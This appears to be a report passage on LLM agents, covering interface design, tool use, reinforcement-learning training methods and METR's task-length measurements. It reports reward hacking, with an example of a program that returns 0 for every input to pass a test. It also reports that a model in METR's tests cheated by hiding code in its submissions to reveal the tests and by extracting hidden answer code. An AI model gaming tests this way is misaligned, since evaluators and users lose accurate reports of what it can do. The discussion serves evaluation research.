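In *SWE-agent*, Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) measured how much an agent's success depends on its commands and the feedback it receives. They tested GPT-4 Turbo, without further training, on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 bugs from real Python projects. A repair counted only if the project's tests passed.

The model fixed 2.67 per cent of the bugs when a search program picked out the files most relevant to each bug and the model wrote a repair in a single attempt. It fixed 11 per cent when it could work step by step through an ordinary Linux command line, and 18 per cent when it used SWE-agent's own commands. The model's parameters were the same throughout, so the improvement came from letting it interact with the code and from the design of the interface. Interaction also took much more computation. The average successful repair cost $0.13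 in a single attempt and $1.67 with SWE-agent.

Yang and colleagues reported that SWE-agent outperformed a command-line agent by 10.7 percentage points, but SWE-agent's prompt included a worked example and the command-line agent's did not. The advantage is 7 points when both prompts include an example and 9 points when neither does.

SWE-agent showed the model 100 lines of a file at a time. Its search command listed the matches in a short summary, and its edit command replaced a range of lines and displayed the result. If an edit introduced a syntax error, the scaffold rejected it and returned an error message. To save space, the scaffold reduced all but the last five outputs to one line each. The researchers changed one of these features at a time.

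| Version of SWE-agent | Bugs fixed (%) |
|---|---|
| Full interface | 18.0 |
| Shows 30 lines of a file at a time | 14.3 |
| Shows the whole file | 12.7 |
| No special edit command | 10.3 |
| Edit command without the syntax check | 15.0 |
| No special search command | 15.7 |
| Search that shows one match at a time | 12.0 |
| Keeps all earlier outputs in full | 15.0 |

The search that showed one match at a time worked like the search box in a text editor, and the model did worse with it than with no search command. The model tended to step through every match, which could use up its budget or its context window. A tool that is convenient for people can therefore make a language model less successful. The smaller differences in the table are less certain, since 2.3 points is only seven bugs.

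The syntax check mattered because errors tended to persist. A model starting to edit had a 90.5 per cent chance of eventually making a valid edit, but after one failed edit the chance fell to 57.2 per cent. But about half of the unsuccessful runs ended with a repair that was wrong or too specific, so a better interface would not have fixed many of the remaining bugs. Raising the $4 limit on each run would probably not have helped much either, because successful runs took a median of only 12 steps, while unsuccessful ones took 21 on average.

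### Interfaces for any program

In 2023 OpenAI introduced function calling, which gave developers a standard way to connect its models to their programs. A developer describes each function and its arguments in a fixed format. The model is trained to return the name of a function and the arguments to use, and the developer's program runs the function.

The Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic published as an open standard in November 2024, specifies how a scaffold connects to a tool. A company that wants agents to use its calendar writes one program that lists the available tools and runs them on request. Any scaffold that follows the standard can then use the calendar. Connecting ten scaffolds to 100 services could take 1,000 pieces of software without a standard, but takes 110 with a standard. Each new connection also brings in outside text, which may contain hostile instructions.

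*From Human Interfaces to Agent Interfaces* (2026) argues for redesigning software so that machines can call it directly. It regards interfaces like SWE-agent's as a temporary fix for programs designed for people. Direct calls would suit new software, but many existing programs offer only windows and buttons.

An agent can use those programs by controlling the screen. The scaffold sends the model a screenshot, and the model outputs either coordinates to click or text to type. The scaffold carries out the action and takes another screenshot. OpenAI's Universe used the same kind of interface in 2016. As late as 2024, Yang and colleagues wrote that language models lacked the visual understanding to operate complex graphical programs directly. OpenAI now says that Astra can work directly in professional scientific software.

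Researchers train some of these models on far broader data than the browser agents of 2017 had. *CUA-SWE* (2026) lists several such projects, including OpenCUA, which provides demonstrations of computer use and models trained on them. *CUA-SWE* itself is a benchmark in which an agent writes code and operates a computer in the same task. A fixed set of tests then checks the finished program and its behavior.

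### The same model with and without tools

Companies now often test the same model with and without tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very difficult questions. *Humanity's Last Exam*, a summary of Anthropic's results, lists Claude Mythos Preview at 56.8 per cent when it could only reason and 64.7 per cent when it could also search the web and run code, a gain of 7.9 points. LLM Reference's *HLE With Tools* lists DeepSeek's own figures for DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813, which scored 42.7 per cent without tools and 60.0 per cent with them, a gain of 17.3 points. The weaker model gained more, perhaps because it lacked more knowledge that a web search could supply, but a comparison of two models tested by different companies can't establish that.

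Some of Claude's gain may not have come from searching or running code. With tools, the model could use up to 3 million tokens in total, and the scaffold condensed the text every 50,000 tokens. Working longer can raise a score without any tool, just as adding counting numbers to each question raised Astra's mathematics score.

A model that can search the web may also find the answers to the test questions. Anthropic blocked websites known to discuss the questions and had another model check the transcripts for cheating. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic (2026) lowered that model's score with tools from 53.1 to 53.0 per cent after an improved check found three more cases. The known cases therefore made little difference to the score, but the check may have missed others.

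Changing only the scaffold can make more difference than adding tools did in these tests. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two results for Astra on a set of unfamiliar game-like environments. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with a scaffold that carried forward the notes Astra saved, and 99.9 per cent with one that preserved its reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations. The second scaffold also cost less to run, at $19,000 instead of $26,000. Astra acted and saw the results in both conditions, so the 37-point difference came from how the scaffold handled its memory and context.

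Tools lowered accuracy on HotpotQA and in SWE-agent's search experiment, but those tests used models from 2022 and 2023, and newer models may use the same tools better. Even a better model can receive a wrong answer from a tool. Gan and colleagues give the example of chest X-rays, where one diagnostic program may recognise an enlarged heart but miss fluid around the lungs, while another does the opposite. They used reinforcement learning to teach a model which programs to trust in each case. The model received a bonus for being right when most of the programs it consulted were wrong, and a penalty for being wrong when most were right. They report an average accuracy gain of 7.5 per cent over the methods they compared theirs with.

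Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agents' Last Doubt* that an agent can complete a task and still have made unnecessary calls, or have asked the user for information it could have looked up. To study such choices, they copied a simulated environment at 1,036 decision points and made the agent take a different kind of action in each copy: ask the user, search, make a reversible change or make an irreversible one. The agent then finished the task on its own, so they could compare what happened after each choice. An ordinary record of a run shows only what happened after the choice the agent made. A small controller trained on the results improved the agent's overall score by up to 0.0575 without changing the agent's own network.

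Toolformer, by contrast, called its tools too rarely. When a call had to be its most likely next output, it made one on 8.5 per cent of the questions in one set and answered 19.3 per cent of the set correctly. When the researchers started a call whenever one was among its ten most likely next outputs, it made a call on every question and answered 26.3 per cent correctly.

Switching off a finished model's tools shows how much it gains from them during a test, but not how much the same tools would help a model that had never learned to use them. Hu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models*, describe how researchers moved from prompting unchanged models to training them on examples of tool use, and then to reinforcement learning. Such training can also change how well a model does without tools. Toolformer's training on tool calls improved its arithmetic even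 with the calculator off. The original GPT-J would probably have gained little from the calculator, because it hadn't been trained to call it. The 25.6 points that Toolformer gained when its tools were on therefore depended on both the calculator and the training. The published scores on Humanity's Last Exam don't include versions of the models without tool training, so they can't separate the effect of the tools from that of the training.

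## Experiments that trained models on the results of their actions

Researchers can separate the effect of tools from the effect of training by training copies of the same model in different ways and comparing them on the same test. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 did this, mostly comparing imitation of recorded examples, as in WebGPT, with reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts.

### From recordings to results

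Training a model by imitation requires someone to record the whole task. For a research report, the recording has to include every search, every page visited and every change of plan, as well as the finished text. In *Beyond Pipelines*, a survey of how developers build agents, Sang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) consider such recordings prohibitively expensive and often infeasible for people to make.

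Training on recordings also doesn't prepare a model for its own mistakes, which contributes to the compounding errors described earlier. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (Srivastava and Aggarwal, 2025) calls this problem "exposure bias". Hu and colleagues add that models often learn too little from fixed recordings about exploring and recovering from errors.

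Reinforcement learning requires many tasks and a reliable way to tell success from failure, but nobody has to write down the right sequence of steps.

### One training round

Take the program that crashes on an empty file. The training software gives the model this task four times, each time with a fresh copy of the project. Because the software picks the model's tokens partly at random, the attempts differ:

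- Attempt 1 adds a check for an empty list, runs the test, reads the second error and widens the check to cover missing data.
- Attempt 2 adds the check for an empty list and stops without running the test again.
- Attempt 3 edits the line that prints the average.
- Attempt 4 runs the failing test over and over until it reaches the step limit.

The software then runs the test on each finished copy. Only attempt 1 passes, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0.

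To turn these rewards into an update, many systems use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method that the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. It compares each attempt with the other attempts at the same task. The result is the attempt's advantage, which *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) defines for M attempts with rewards R as

(R − μ) / σ, where σ = √( Σ(R − μ)² / M )

and μ is the average reward. Here μ is 0.25, and σ is √((0.75² + 3 × 0.25²) / 4), or about 0.433. The successful attempt gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 ≈ 1.73, and each of the others gets −0.25 / 0.433 ≈ −0.58.

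A backward pass then adjusts the network's parameters to make the tokens of attempt 1 more likely and those of the other attempts less likely, in proportion to their advantages. The method limits the size of each change. Let r be a token's new probability divided by its old one, and A its advantage. Training tries to increase

min( rA, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A )

where "clip" keeps r between the two limits. If ε is 0.2, there is nothing more to gain from a token in attempt 1 once its probability reaches 1.2 times the old value, or from a token in the other attempts once it falls to 0.8 times. The updated model then makes new attempts, and the cycle repeats.

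Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, so the update makes the sensible first edit in attempt 2 less likely and would make any pointless step in attempt 1 more likely. These mistakes tend to cancel out over many attempts, because useful steps should appear more often in successes than in failures.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that dividing by σ gives more weight to tasks that nearly all attempts pass or nearly all fail. A single success in 16 attempts gets an advantage of 3.87, but if half of the attempts succeed, each success gets an advantage of 1. If all the attempts receive the same reward, none differs from the average and the model learns nothing from the task.

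The update usually leaves out the tool results. In attempt 1, the test program, not the model, wrote the two error messages and the report that the test passed. Including them would train the model to write such messages itself, which doesn't help it repair programs. The results stay in the model's input, so they still influence its next action.

In *Search-R1*, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 7 billion parameters to use a search engine. The model answered 43.1 per cent of questions correctly when the training update left out the retrieved text, and 34.3 per cent when the update included it.

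### Reasoning learned from correct answers

OpenAI used large-scale reinforcement learning to train its o1 model to reason in 2024, but DeepSeek was more open about its method. It released its R1 models for anyone to download and described their training in a January 2025 preprint, *DeepSeek-R1*. *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version by Guo, Yang and colleagues, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, in September 2025.

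The simplest version, R1-Zero, started from a pretrained model and received no recorded solutions. It was prompted to write its reasoning and then an answer. It made 16 attempts at each question, and the software scored them by the group-relative method. Half of the reward was for a correct final answer, and half was for putting the reasoning and answer in the required format. For programming problems, the software checked answers by running the model's code on test cases.

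During training, R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics contest for school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. Taking the most common of several answers raised it to 86.7 per cent. The reasoning traces also grew longer, although the reward didn't depend on length. The model increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches, and it suddenly began to use the word "wait" much more often when it went back over a solution. Part of the improvement came from DeepSeek doubling the maximum length of an attempt late in training, after which both the score and the length of the traces jumped.

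R1-Zero's traces were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. DeepSeek therefore began training the final R1 model by having it imitate several thousand traces that were easier to read. The model scored 59.0 per cent on AIME after this stage, and reinforcement learning then raised its score to 74.0 per cent. This comparison is not a fair test of imitation, because the set of traces was small and DeepSeek wanted them partly for their style.

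R1 could not use a search engine or a calculator. During training, the software ran R1's programs only after the model had finished writing them, so the model never received error messages to respond to. R1 was not an agent by this report's definition, but its training depended on the consequences of its outputs.

In Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, an outside researcher called DeepSeek's model "quite influential" among AI researchers. Guo and colleagues expected tool use to be easy to add, and others were already adding it.

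### The same training with tools

In *ReTool*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained copies of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to solve mathematics problems. Some copies could write short programs as they reasoned. The scaffold ran each program and returned its output or error message. The reward was 1 for a correct final answer and −1 for a wrong one.

| Training | AIME 2024 (%) | AIME 2025 (%) |
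|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model's | 26.7 | not given |
| Imitation, with the code tool | 40.9 | 34.5 |
| Imitation and reinforcement learning, text only | 40.0 | 36.7 |
| Imitation and reinforcement learning, with the code tool | 67.0 | 49.3 |

On the 2024 problems, reinforcement learning raised the model's score by 26.1 points after it had learned to imitate tool use. Reinforcement learning with the tool scored 27.0 points higher than reinforcement learning with text alone, even though the text-only version trained for 1,080 steps and the tool version for only 400. The large gain therefore required both reinforcement learning and the tool. The comparison doesn't show how much the model could have improved by imitating more recordings.

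The reward did not depend on whether the model used the tool or whether its programs ran. Even so, by the end of training nearly 98 per cent of responses contained code, and the programs were almost five times as long as at the start. The full responses were 40 per cent shorter, probably because code had replaced long calculations in words. The model also learned to correct its programs after reading an error message.

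In *Search-R1*, the tool was a search engine that returned three passages from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. The prompt included instructions for requesting a search but didn't recommend any particular way of using the tool. An answer earned a reward only if it exactly matched the correct one. Jin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models on two sets of questions and tested them on those two and five others.

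The instruction-trained version with 7 billion parameters averaged 38.5 per cent after this training. It scored 20.6 and 23.9 per cent with two methods that only prompted the model to search as it reasoned, and 30.4 per cent when the software looked up passages for each question before the model answered. Reinforcement learning without a search engine gave 27.1 per cent. As in ReTool, neither the tool nor the training alone accounts for the result. The gains were smaller for a model with 3 billion parameters.

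Training on rewards did not always work better than training by imitation. *SENTINEL* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model for customer service in a simulated shop. The model looked up orders, talked to a customer played by another language model, and made cancellations, exchanges and returns. To succeed, it had to leave the shop's database in the right state and give the customer the required information.

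Ordinary reinforcement learning used a fixed set of practice tasks. SENTINEL instead used a language model to read the agent's failed attempts and list recurring errors, such as choosing the wrong variant of a product. The system then generated new tasks that tested those weaknesses. It wrote each customer's request only after running a sequence of tool calls that worked, so every task had a solution.

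| Training | Tasks completed (%) |
|---|---|
| None beyond the original model's | 66.4 |
| Reinforcement learning on fixed tasks | 69.0 |
| Reinforcement learning with SENTINEL | 74.9 |
| Imitation of 2,872 recordings | 74.3 |
| Imitation, then fixed tasks | 68.1 |
| Imitation, then SENTINEL | 78.1 |

Imitation alone did about as well as SENTINEL alone, and much better than reinforcement learning on fixed tasks. Reinforcement learning on those fixed tasks after imitation undid most of the gain. Imitation followed by practice on the agent's weaknesses worked best. The experiment used one small model in one simulated shop, but the results suggest that the choice of practice tasks can matter as much as the choice between imitation and reward.

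Large developers also combine the two methods. According to Sang and colleagues, the Chinese company Moonshot generated tool-use recordings on a large scale for its K2 model and added several stages of reinforcement learning.

### Rare rewards and slow environments

The group-relative method needs some attempts at a task to succeed and others to fail. If a model succeeds once in 100 attempts, a group of 16 contains at least one success about 15 per cent of the time. If it succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, the figure falls to 0.16 per cent, and the model learns nothing from nearly all of the computation. Wang and colleagues discarded groups in which all the attempts had passed or all had failed.

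The browser agents of 2017 faced the same problem, but they started out clicking almost at random, whereas R1-Zero could solve 15.6 per cent of the AIME problems at the start of training. At that rate, a group of 16 attempts would contain two or three successes on average, although most would be on easy problems. This supports Shunyu Yao's argument that reinforcement learning became general only when it could start from a pretrained language model.

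Longer tasks also make it harder to work out which steps led to the reward. If an agent takes 300 steps and fails because of one, the group-relative method lowers the probability of all 300. The survey *Rethinking Agentic Reinforcement Learning In Large Language Models* (2026) describes HiPER, a system that addresses this by dividing the agent into a planner and an executor and estimating advantages at both levels.

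Checking a mathematical answer takes almost no time, but testing a large software project is slow. Guo and colleagues say this is why they did not apply reinforcement learning extensively to software engineering, where R1 improved little on its predecessor. Feng and colleagues ran many isolated copies of their code tool in parallel to avoid waiting for slow programs. Wang and colleagues used 64 graphics processors for their experiments, although their model was small.

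Live websites are also difficult to train on because a page may change its layout or show a pop-up between attempts, so the same clicks can succeed once and fail the next time. World of Bits avoided this by using saved copies of websites, but an agent trained on copies may be unprepared for changes on the real ones.

Training can also become unstable. In Jin and colleagues' experiments, the group-relative method learned faster than proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older method that uses an extra network to estimate future reward. But after many steps, the model's reward collapsed with the group-relative method and remained stable with PPO.

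### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means earning reward in training, or a score in a test, in a way the designers did not intend. It is possible whenever the scoring method accepts something the designers would reject. In the failing-test example, the designers want a program that calculates averages correctly, but the software checks only that the program returns 0 for an empty file.

Suppose one attempt repairs the program properly, another makes it return 0 for every file, and two fail. If the suite contains only the one test, the rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0. The average is 0.5 and σ is 0.5, so the proper repair and the useless program both get an advantage of 1, and the update makes both more likely. If the useless program is easier to write, it may earn the reward more often and eventually replace the proper repair.

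More tests would catch this trick, but the model can still find shortcuts that the tests miss, because it makes a very large number of attempts and the update reinforces any shortcut that earns a reward. The model doesn't need to understand the scoring method or intend to cheat for this to happen.

Learned scoring methods are especially vulnerable to exploitation. For tasks such as writing, where no program can check the answer, Guo and colleagues at DeepSeek used reward models trained to predict which responses are better. They found that a language model could learn to exploit a reward model's errors if training continued long enough, so they avoided reward models for reasoning tasks. In the final stage of R1's training, they used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps.

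Fixed scoring rules can also miss errors. In the simulated shop, an agent could leave the database in the correct final state without first verifying the customer's identity, so Wang and colleagues subtracted 0.5 from the reward if the agent changed anything before the required identity check. They also subtracted 0.15 each time it repeated an identical tool call, and smaller amounts for badly formatted calls and excessive length. They suggest that repetitive tool use or exploitation of the reward may explain why training on fixed tasks made the imitation-trained model worse.

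Feng and colleagues, by contrast, discouraged reward hacking by rewarding only the final answer. A bonus for working code might have encouraged programs that ran but served no purpose. This makes sense for mathematics, where a wrong method rarely matters if the answer is right. It makes less sense for customer service, where a model could reach the correct result and still do harm by giving a stranger access to someone's account.

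### New abilities or greater reliability

Researchers disagree about whether this training teaches a model to solve new problems or only makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. The usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better when given one attempt per problem, but the original models did better when given many. The original models could already produce the kinds of solutions that the trained ones used. The paper concludes that the original model limits what this training can achieve, whereas imitating a stronger model could add new ways of reasoning.

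The ranking can reverse when the models get more attempts. Suppose the original model solves problem A in 30 per cent of attempts and problem B in 2 per cent. Training then makes the model favour the solution it already found more often, so it solves A in 90 per cent of attempts but never solves B. With one attempt at each problem, the average success rate rises from 16 to 45 per cent. With 256 attempts at each, the original model almost always solves both, while the trained model solves only A.

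Lucky guesses can inflate pass@k. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would find the right one within 256 attempts about 23 per cent of the time. Lucky guesses are much less of a concern for programming problems, where a solution has to pass a set of tests.

*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) makes the strongest opposing claim, reporting that reinforcement learning extended what an agent could do on tasks that require combining tool calls. The paper compares an original model with versions trained by imitation and by reinforcement learning on matched data. It argues that pass@k is incomplete for agents because it ignores how many times an agent can interact with its environment during an attempt, so it adds a second limit, T, on those interactions.

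In the failing-test example, interaction could make a difference because the second error appears only after the first repair. A model that has learned to run the test again can read that error, while one that always stops after one edit would have to guess it, however many attempts it makes.

Other papers from 2026 also disagree. *Rethinking Agentic Reinforcement Learning In Large Language Models* says the limits of the original models remain "largely unbreached", and attributes this to sparse rewards, the vast number of possible actions and models learning only from their own attempts. The title of *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* asserts that training can go beyond the original model when it follows a curriculum, a planned progression of tasks.

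These positions conflict less than they seem to, because the pessimistic results come from models that answer without interacting with anything, while the result for agents comes from tasks that require interaction. The evidence that training makes success more likely on a single attempt is much clearer than the evidence that it creates new abilities, which is still narrow.

For long tasks, greater reliability can look like a new ability. Suppose a model has to get 50 steps right in a row and can't recover from a mistake. If it gets each step right 90 per cent of the time, it completes the task in about 0.5 per cent of attempts. At 99 per cent per step, it succeeds in about 60 per cent. The two models would have almost the same pass@1,000 score, because even the weaker one would almost certainly succeed at least once in 1,000 attempts, but a company can't let an agent make 1,000 attempts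 on its live customer database.

### What the update depends on

Suppose the owners of the averaging program rewrite the test so that an empty file must give the message "no data" instead of 0. Retraining a model on the old recordings produces the same policy, because the recordings haven't changed. Reinforcement learning now rewards different attempts, so it produces a different policy. Kenton and colleagues identify agents by checking for this kind of change, in which different consequences lead to a different policy.

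Giving a model tools is a separate change from training it on the results of its actions. After imitation training, WebGPT could search the web and read what it found, but it had been trained only to imitate what people did. R1-Zero had no tools, yet its training depended on whether its answers were correct and its programs passed their tests. Training on results is therefore a larger departure from prediction than tool use is, though an agent also needs some way to act.

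Some imitation training uses the results of actions to choose which examples the model copies. Toolformer kept only the tool calls whose results helped it predict text, and Feng and colleagues removed recordings that ended in a wrong answer before training their model to imitate the rest. During this training, neither model kept learning from new attempts of its own.

Training on results favours behaviour that passes tests, but many different internal processes could produce that behaviour, so it doesn't prove that the model's goal is to pass them. The argument also doesn't depend on whether reinforcement learning creates new abilities. In the earlier example of 100 files, the model could already write both versions of the next line, and the reward changed only which one it wrote.

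## Measurements of task length and real-world use

Most of the experiments so far changed one part of an agent and compared scores on short tests. They don't show how large a job a finished agent can complete, or how much of such a job people hand over to it. METR's time horizon measures the size of the job. Companies that sell agents have begun to publish records of what people let the agents do.

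### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first measures how long people take to finish each task, as *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. It hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and asks them to work as quickly as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the length is √(1 × 4), or two hours. For some tasks METR has no reliable times, so it uses experts' estimates.

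The people being timed know little about each project beforehand, so their times resemble those of a new employee. Someone who already maintains the project might need much less time.

METR then has an agent make six separate attempts at each task, and software scores the results. METR fits a logistic curve to the scores, which gives the probability of success for each human working time. The 50 per cent horizon is the working time at which that probability is 50 per cent. It measures how hard a task is, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

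On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50 per cent horizon of 289 minutes but an 80 per cent horizon of only 27, as reported in The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. These two points determine the whole curve. If P is the probability of success on a task that takes people t minutes, the odds are

P / (1 − P) = (289 / t)^k

For a 27-minute task the odds of success are 0.8 to 0.2, or 4, so k is about 0.585. For a one-hour task the odds are (289 / 60)^0.585 ≈ 2.5, a success rate of about 71 per cent. Each doubling of the task's length cuts the odds by a third, so an eight-hour task has a success rate of about 43 per cent.

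Small errors that build up over a long task can't explain all of this gap. If an agent ran the same risk of a fatal mistake for every minute a task takes a human, a 50 per cent horizon of 289 minutes would imply an 80 per cent horizon of about 93 minutes, more than three times the measured one. Differences between tasks probably account for much of the rest. METR found that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, an agent using GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the remainder. A company therefore learns more from trying an agent on its own kind of work than from the average curve.

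Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a graph of 50 per cent success doesn't address reliability at all. METR replies that the 50 and 80 per cent horizons have grown at similar rates. It adds that measuring a 99 per cent horizon would take many more very short tasks, and that a few broken tasks would be enough to spoil the result. The 50 per cent figure is useful for tracking progress, but a company that can't check the agent's work needs a far higher success rate.

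### From four minutes to more than 16 hours

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure and found that the horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. The first five rows below come from that revision.

| Model | Date | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
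|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
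| Claude Mythos Preview | Added May 2026 | At least 16 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

METR corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting in March 2026. According to its note *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, the correction lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent, so the January figures for the later models are somewhat too high.

The choice of tasks also affects the trend. With the enlarged suite, METR (2026) raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55 per cent and lowered those for two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 per cent. As a result, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The growth from minutes to hours is far too large for such revisions to explain, but they make any precise doubling time doubtful.

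The human times used to measure task length have also become less certain, because METR measured them for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in the enlarged suite. Nathan Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the people METR timed were also a very small and biased sample.

### Why the strongest models are hard to measure

The halfway point of the curve is hard to locate when a model fails few of the tasks, as with Astra's horizon without a reasoning trace. Opus 4.6 completed some of the hardest tasks in METR's suite, which is why its interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, written after she joined METR, does not take the 12-hour figure literally. Her colleague David Rein wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it" (quoted in Lee, 2026, *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*).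 METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite.

Cheating also makes task length hard to measure. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected cheating, a form of reward hacking, more often than in any other public model it had tested on the same scaffold. In one task the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests it would face, and in another it extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer. The estimate of the model's task length depends almost entirely on how METR scores such attempts.

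| Scoring of attempts with cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

The usual rule counts cheating as failure, which can understate an agent's ability because the agent might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting the attempt as a success credits the agent with work it skipped. Excluding such attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most. METR considers none of the three figures robust. Based on other benchmarks and the long-term trend, METR judged that the model was not significantly ahead of its rivals on software and research tasks.

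*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which METR published on 20 November 2026, adds tasks that should take people far longer than those in the original suite. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish added tasks that would take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months. These second-hand figures deserve caution, especially as the human times for the longest tasks are estimates.

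The assessment also included work that software can't score. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). These weaknesses are consistent with reinforcement learning's reliance on answers that a program can check, and the older time-horizon tasks all have such answers. *How to game the METR plot* similarly argues that the measure covers the skills AI companies concentrate on.

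METR has tried measuring money instead of time. Its "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement. Below that budget the agent is cheaper, and above it the person is. The test was to speed up the training of a small language model, starting from a version that volunteers had already improved many times. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports horizons between $0 and $3,300 for six models. The two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, achieved speedups of only about 1 and 1.5 per cent. The measure counts partial progress and has no fixed longest task, but METR considers its estimate of the human cost very uncertain.

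### How people supervise agents at work

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined millions of interactions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and with agents that other developers had built on its models. Over three months, the 99.9th percentile for uninterrupted work in Claude Code rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. Only about one stretch of work in a thousand lasted longer, so these figures are a poor guide to a typical session.

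The growth was smooth across Anthropic's model releases. If better models alone had caused it, it should have jumped with each release. Anthropic concludes that existing models can work more independently than people let them.

By default, Claude Code asks the user before it takes many actions, but users can approve everything automatically. They did so in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, and more often as they gained experience. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so they seem to have moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong. This is a reasonable way to supervise edits that a programmer can undo, but it offers less protection against irreversible actions, such as emailing a customer, because the interruption may come too late.

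Between August and December 2025, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks of Anthropic's staff doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Anthropic uses the term "deployment overhang" for the gap between what models could do alone and what people let them do.

OpenAI has studied how often agents complete its researchers' tasks. In September, Help Net Security (2026) reported in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* that when agents succeeded at tasks of four to eight hours, over half of those tasks had still needed human intervention. OpenAI's November update, *Research acceleration* (2026), estimates how often agents succeed without help. From March to October, the estimated rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent for tasks of four to eight hours.

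The averages combine kinds of work with very different success rates. Agents succeeded alone on 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35 per cent of those that involved launching one, and 25 per cent of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. Some work that looks complete contains mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

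Both companies were studying their own products, but an outside investigation supports the general picture of agents working under human direction. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's research and reported in November that people remained in control and that most of the speedup came from their using models as research assistants. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR also saw "some signs that fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon".

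### What the two kinds of measurement record

METR's tests measure what an agent can finish without human intervention, while usage data show what people ask it to do and when they stop it. A user may divide a large job into short requests because the agent fails at the whole job or because the user wants to see each part.

The units also differ. Anthropic contrasts its 45-minute stretches with METR's estimate of nearly five hours for Opus 4.5, but the 45 minutes are the agent's working time and the five hours are human working time. If an agent works five times as fast as a person, 45 minutes of its work corresponds to almost four hours of human work. The longest stretches may therefore be much closer to METR's estimate than they appear, and the overhang may be smaller.

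OpenAI's figures are easier to compare with METR's because they also sort tasks by human working time. If each October success rate is placed at the logarithmic midpoint of its time range, a logistic curve through the rates crosses 50 per cent at about 2.2 hours. That is far below the working week reported for GPT-6 Astra on METR's new tasks. The curve is rough because it is based on only two points, and OpenAI's figures cover agents in use over the whole month, not just its best model.

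In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam uses this kind of data to argue that tests greatly exaggerate what agents can do in practice. He puts the horizon for 80 per cent success on real tasks at about nine minutes at Google and, after his own adjustments, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extrapolating from METR's results gives horizons 41 and 33 times as long, respectively.

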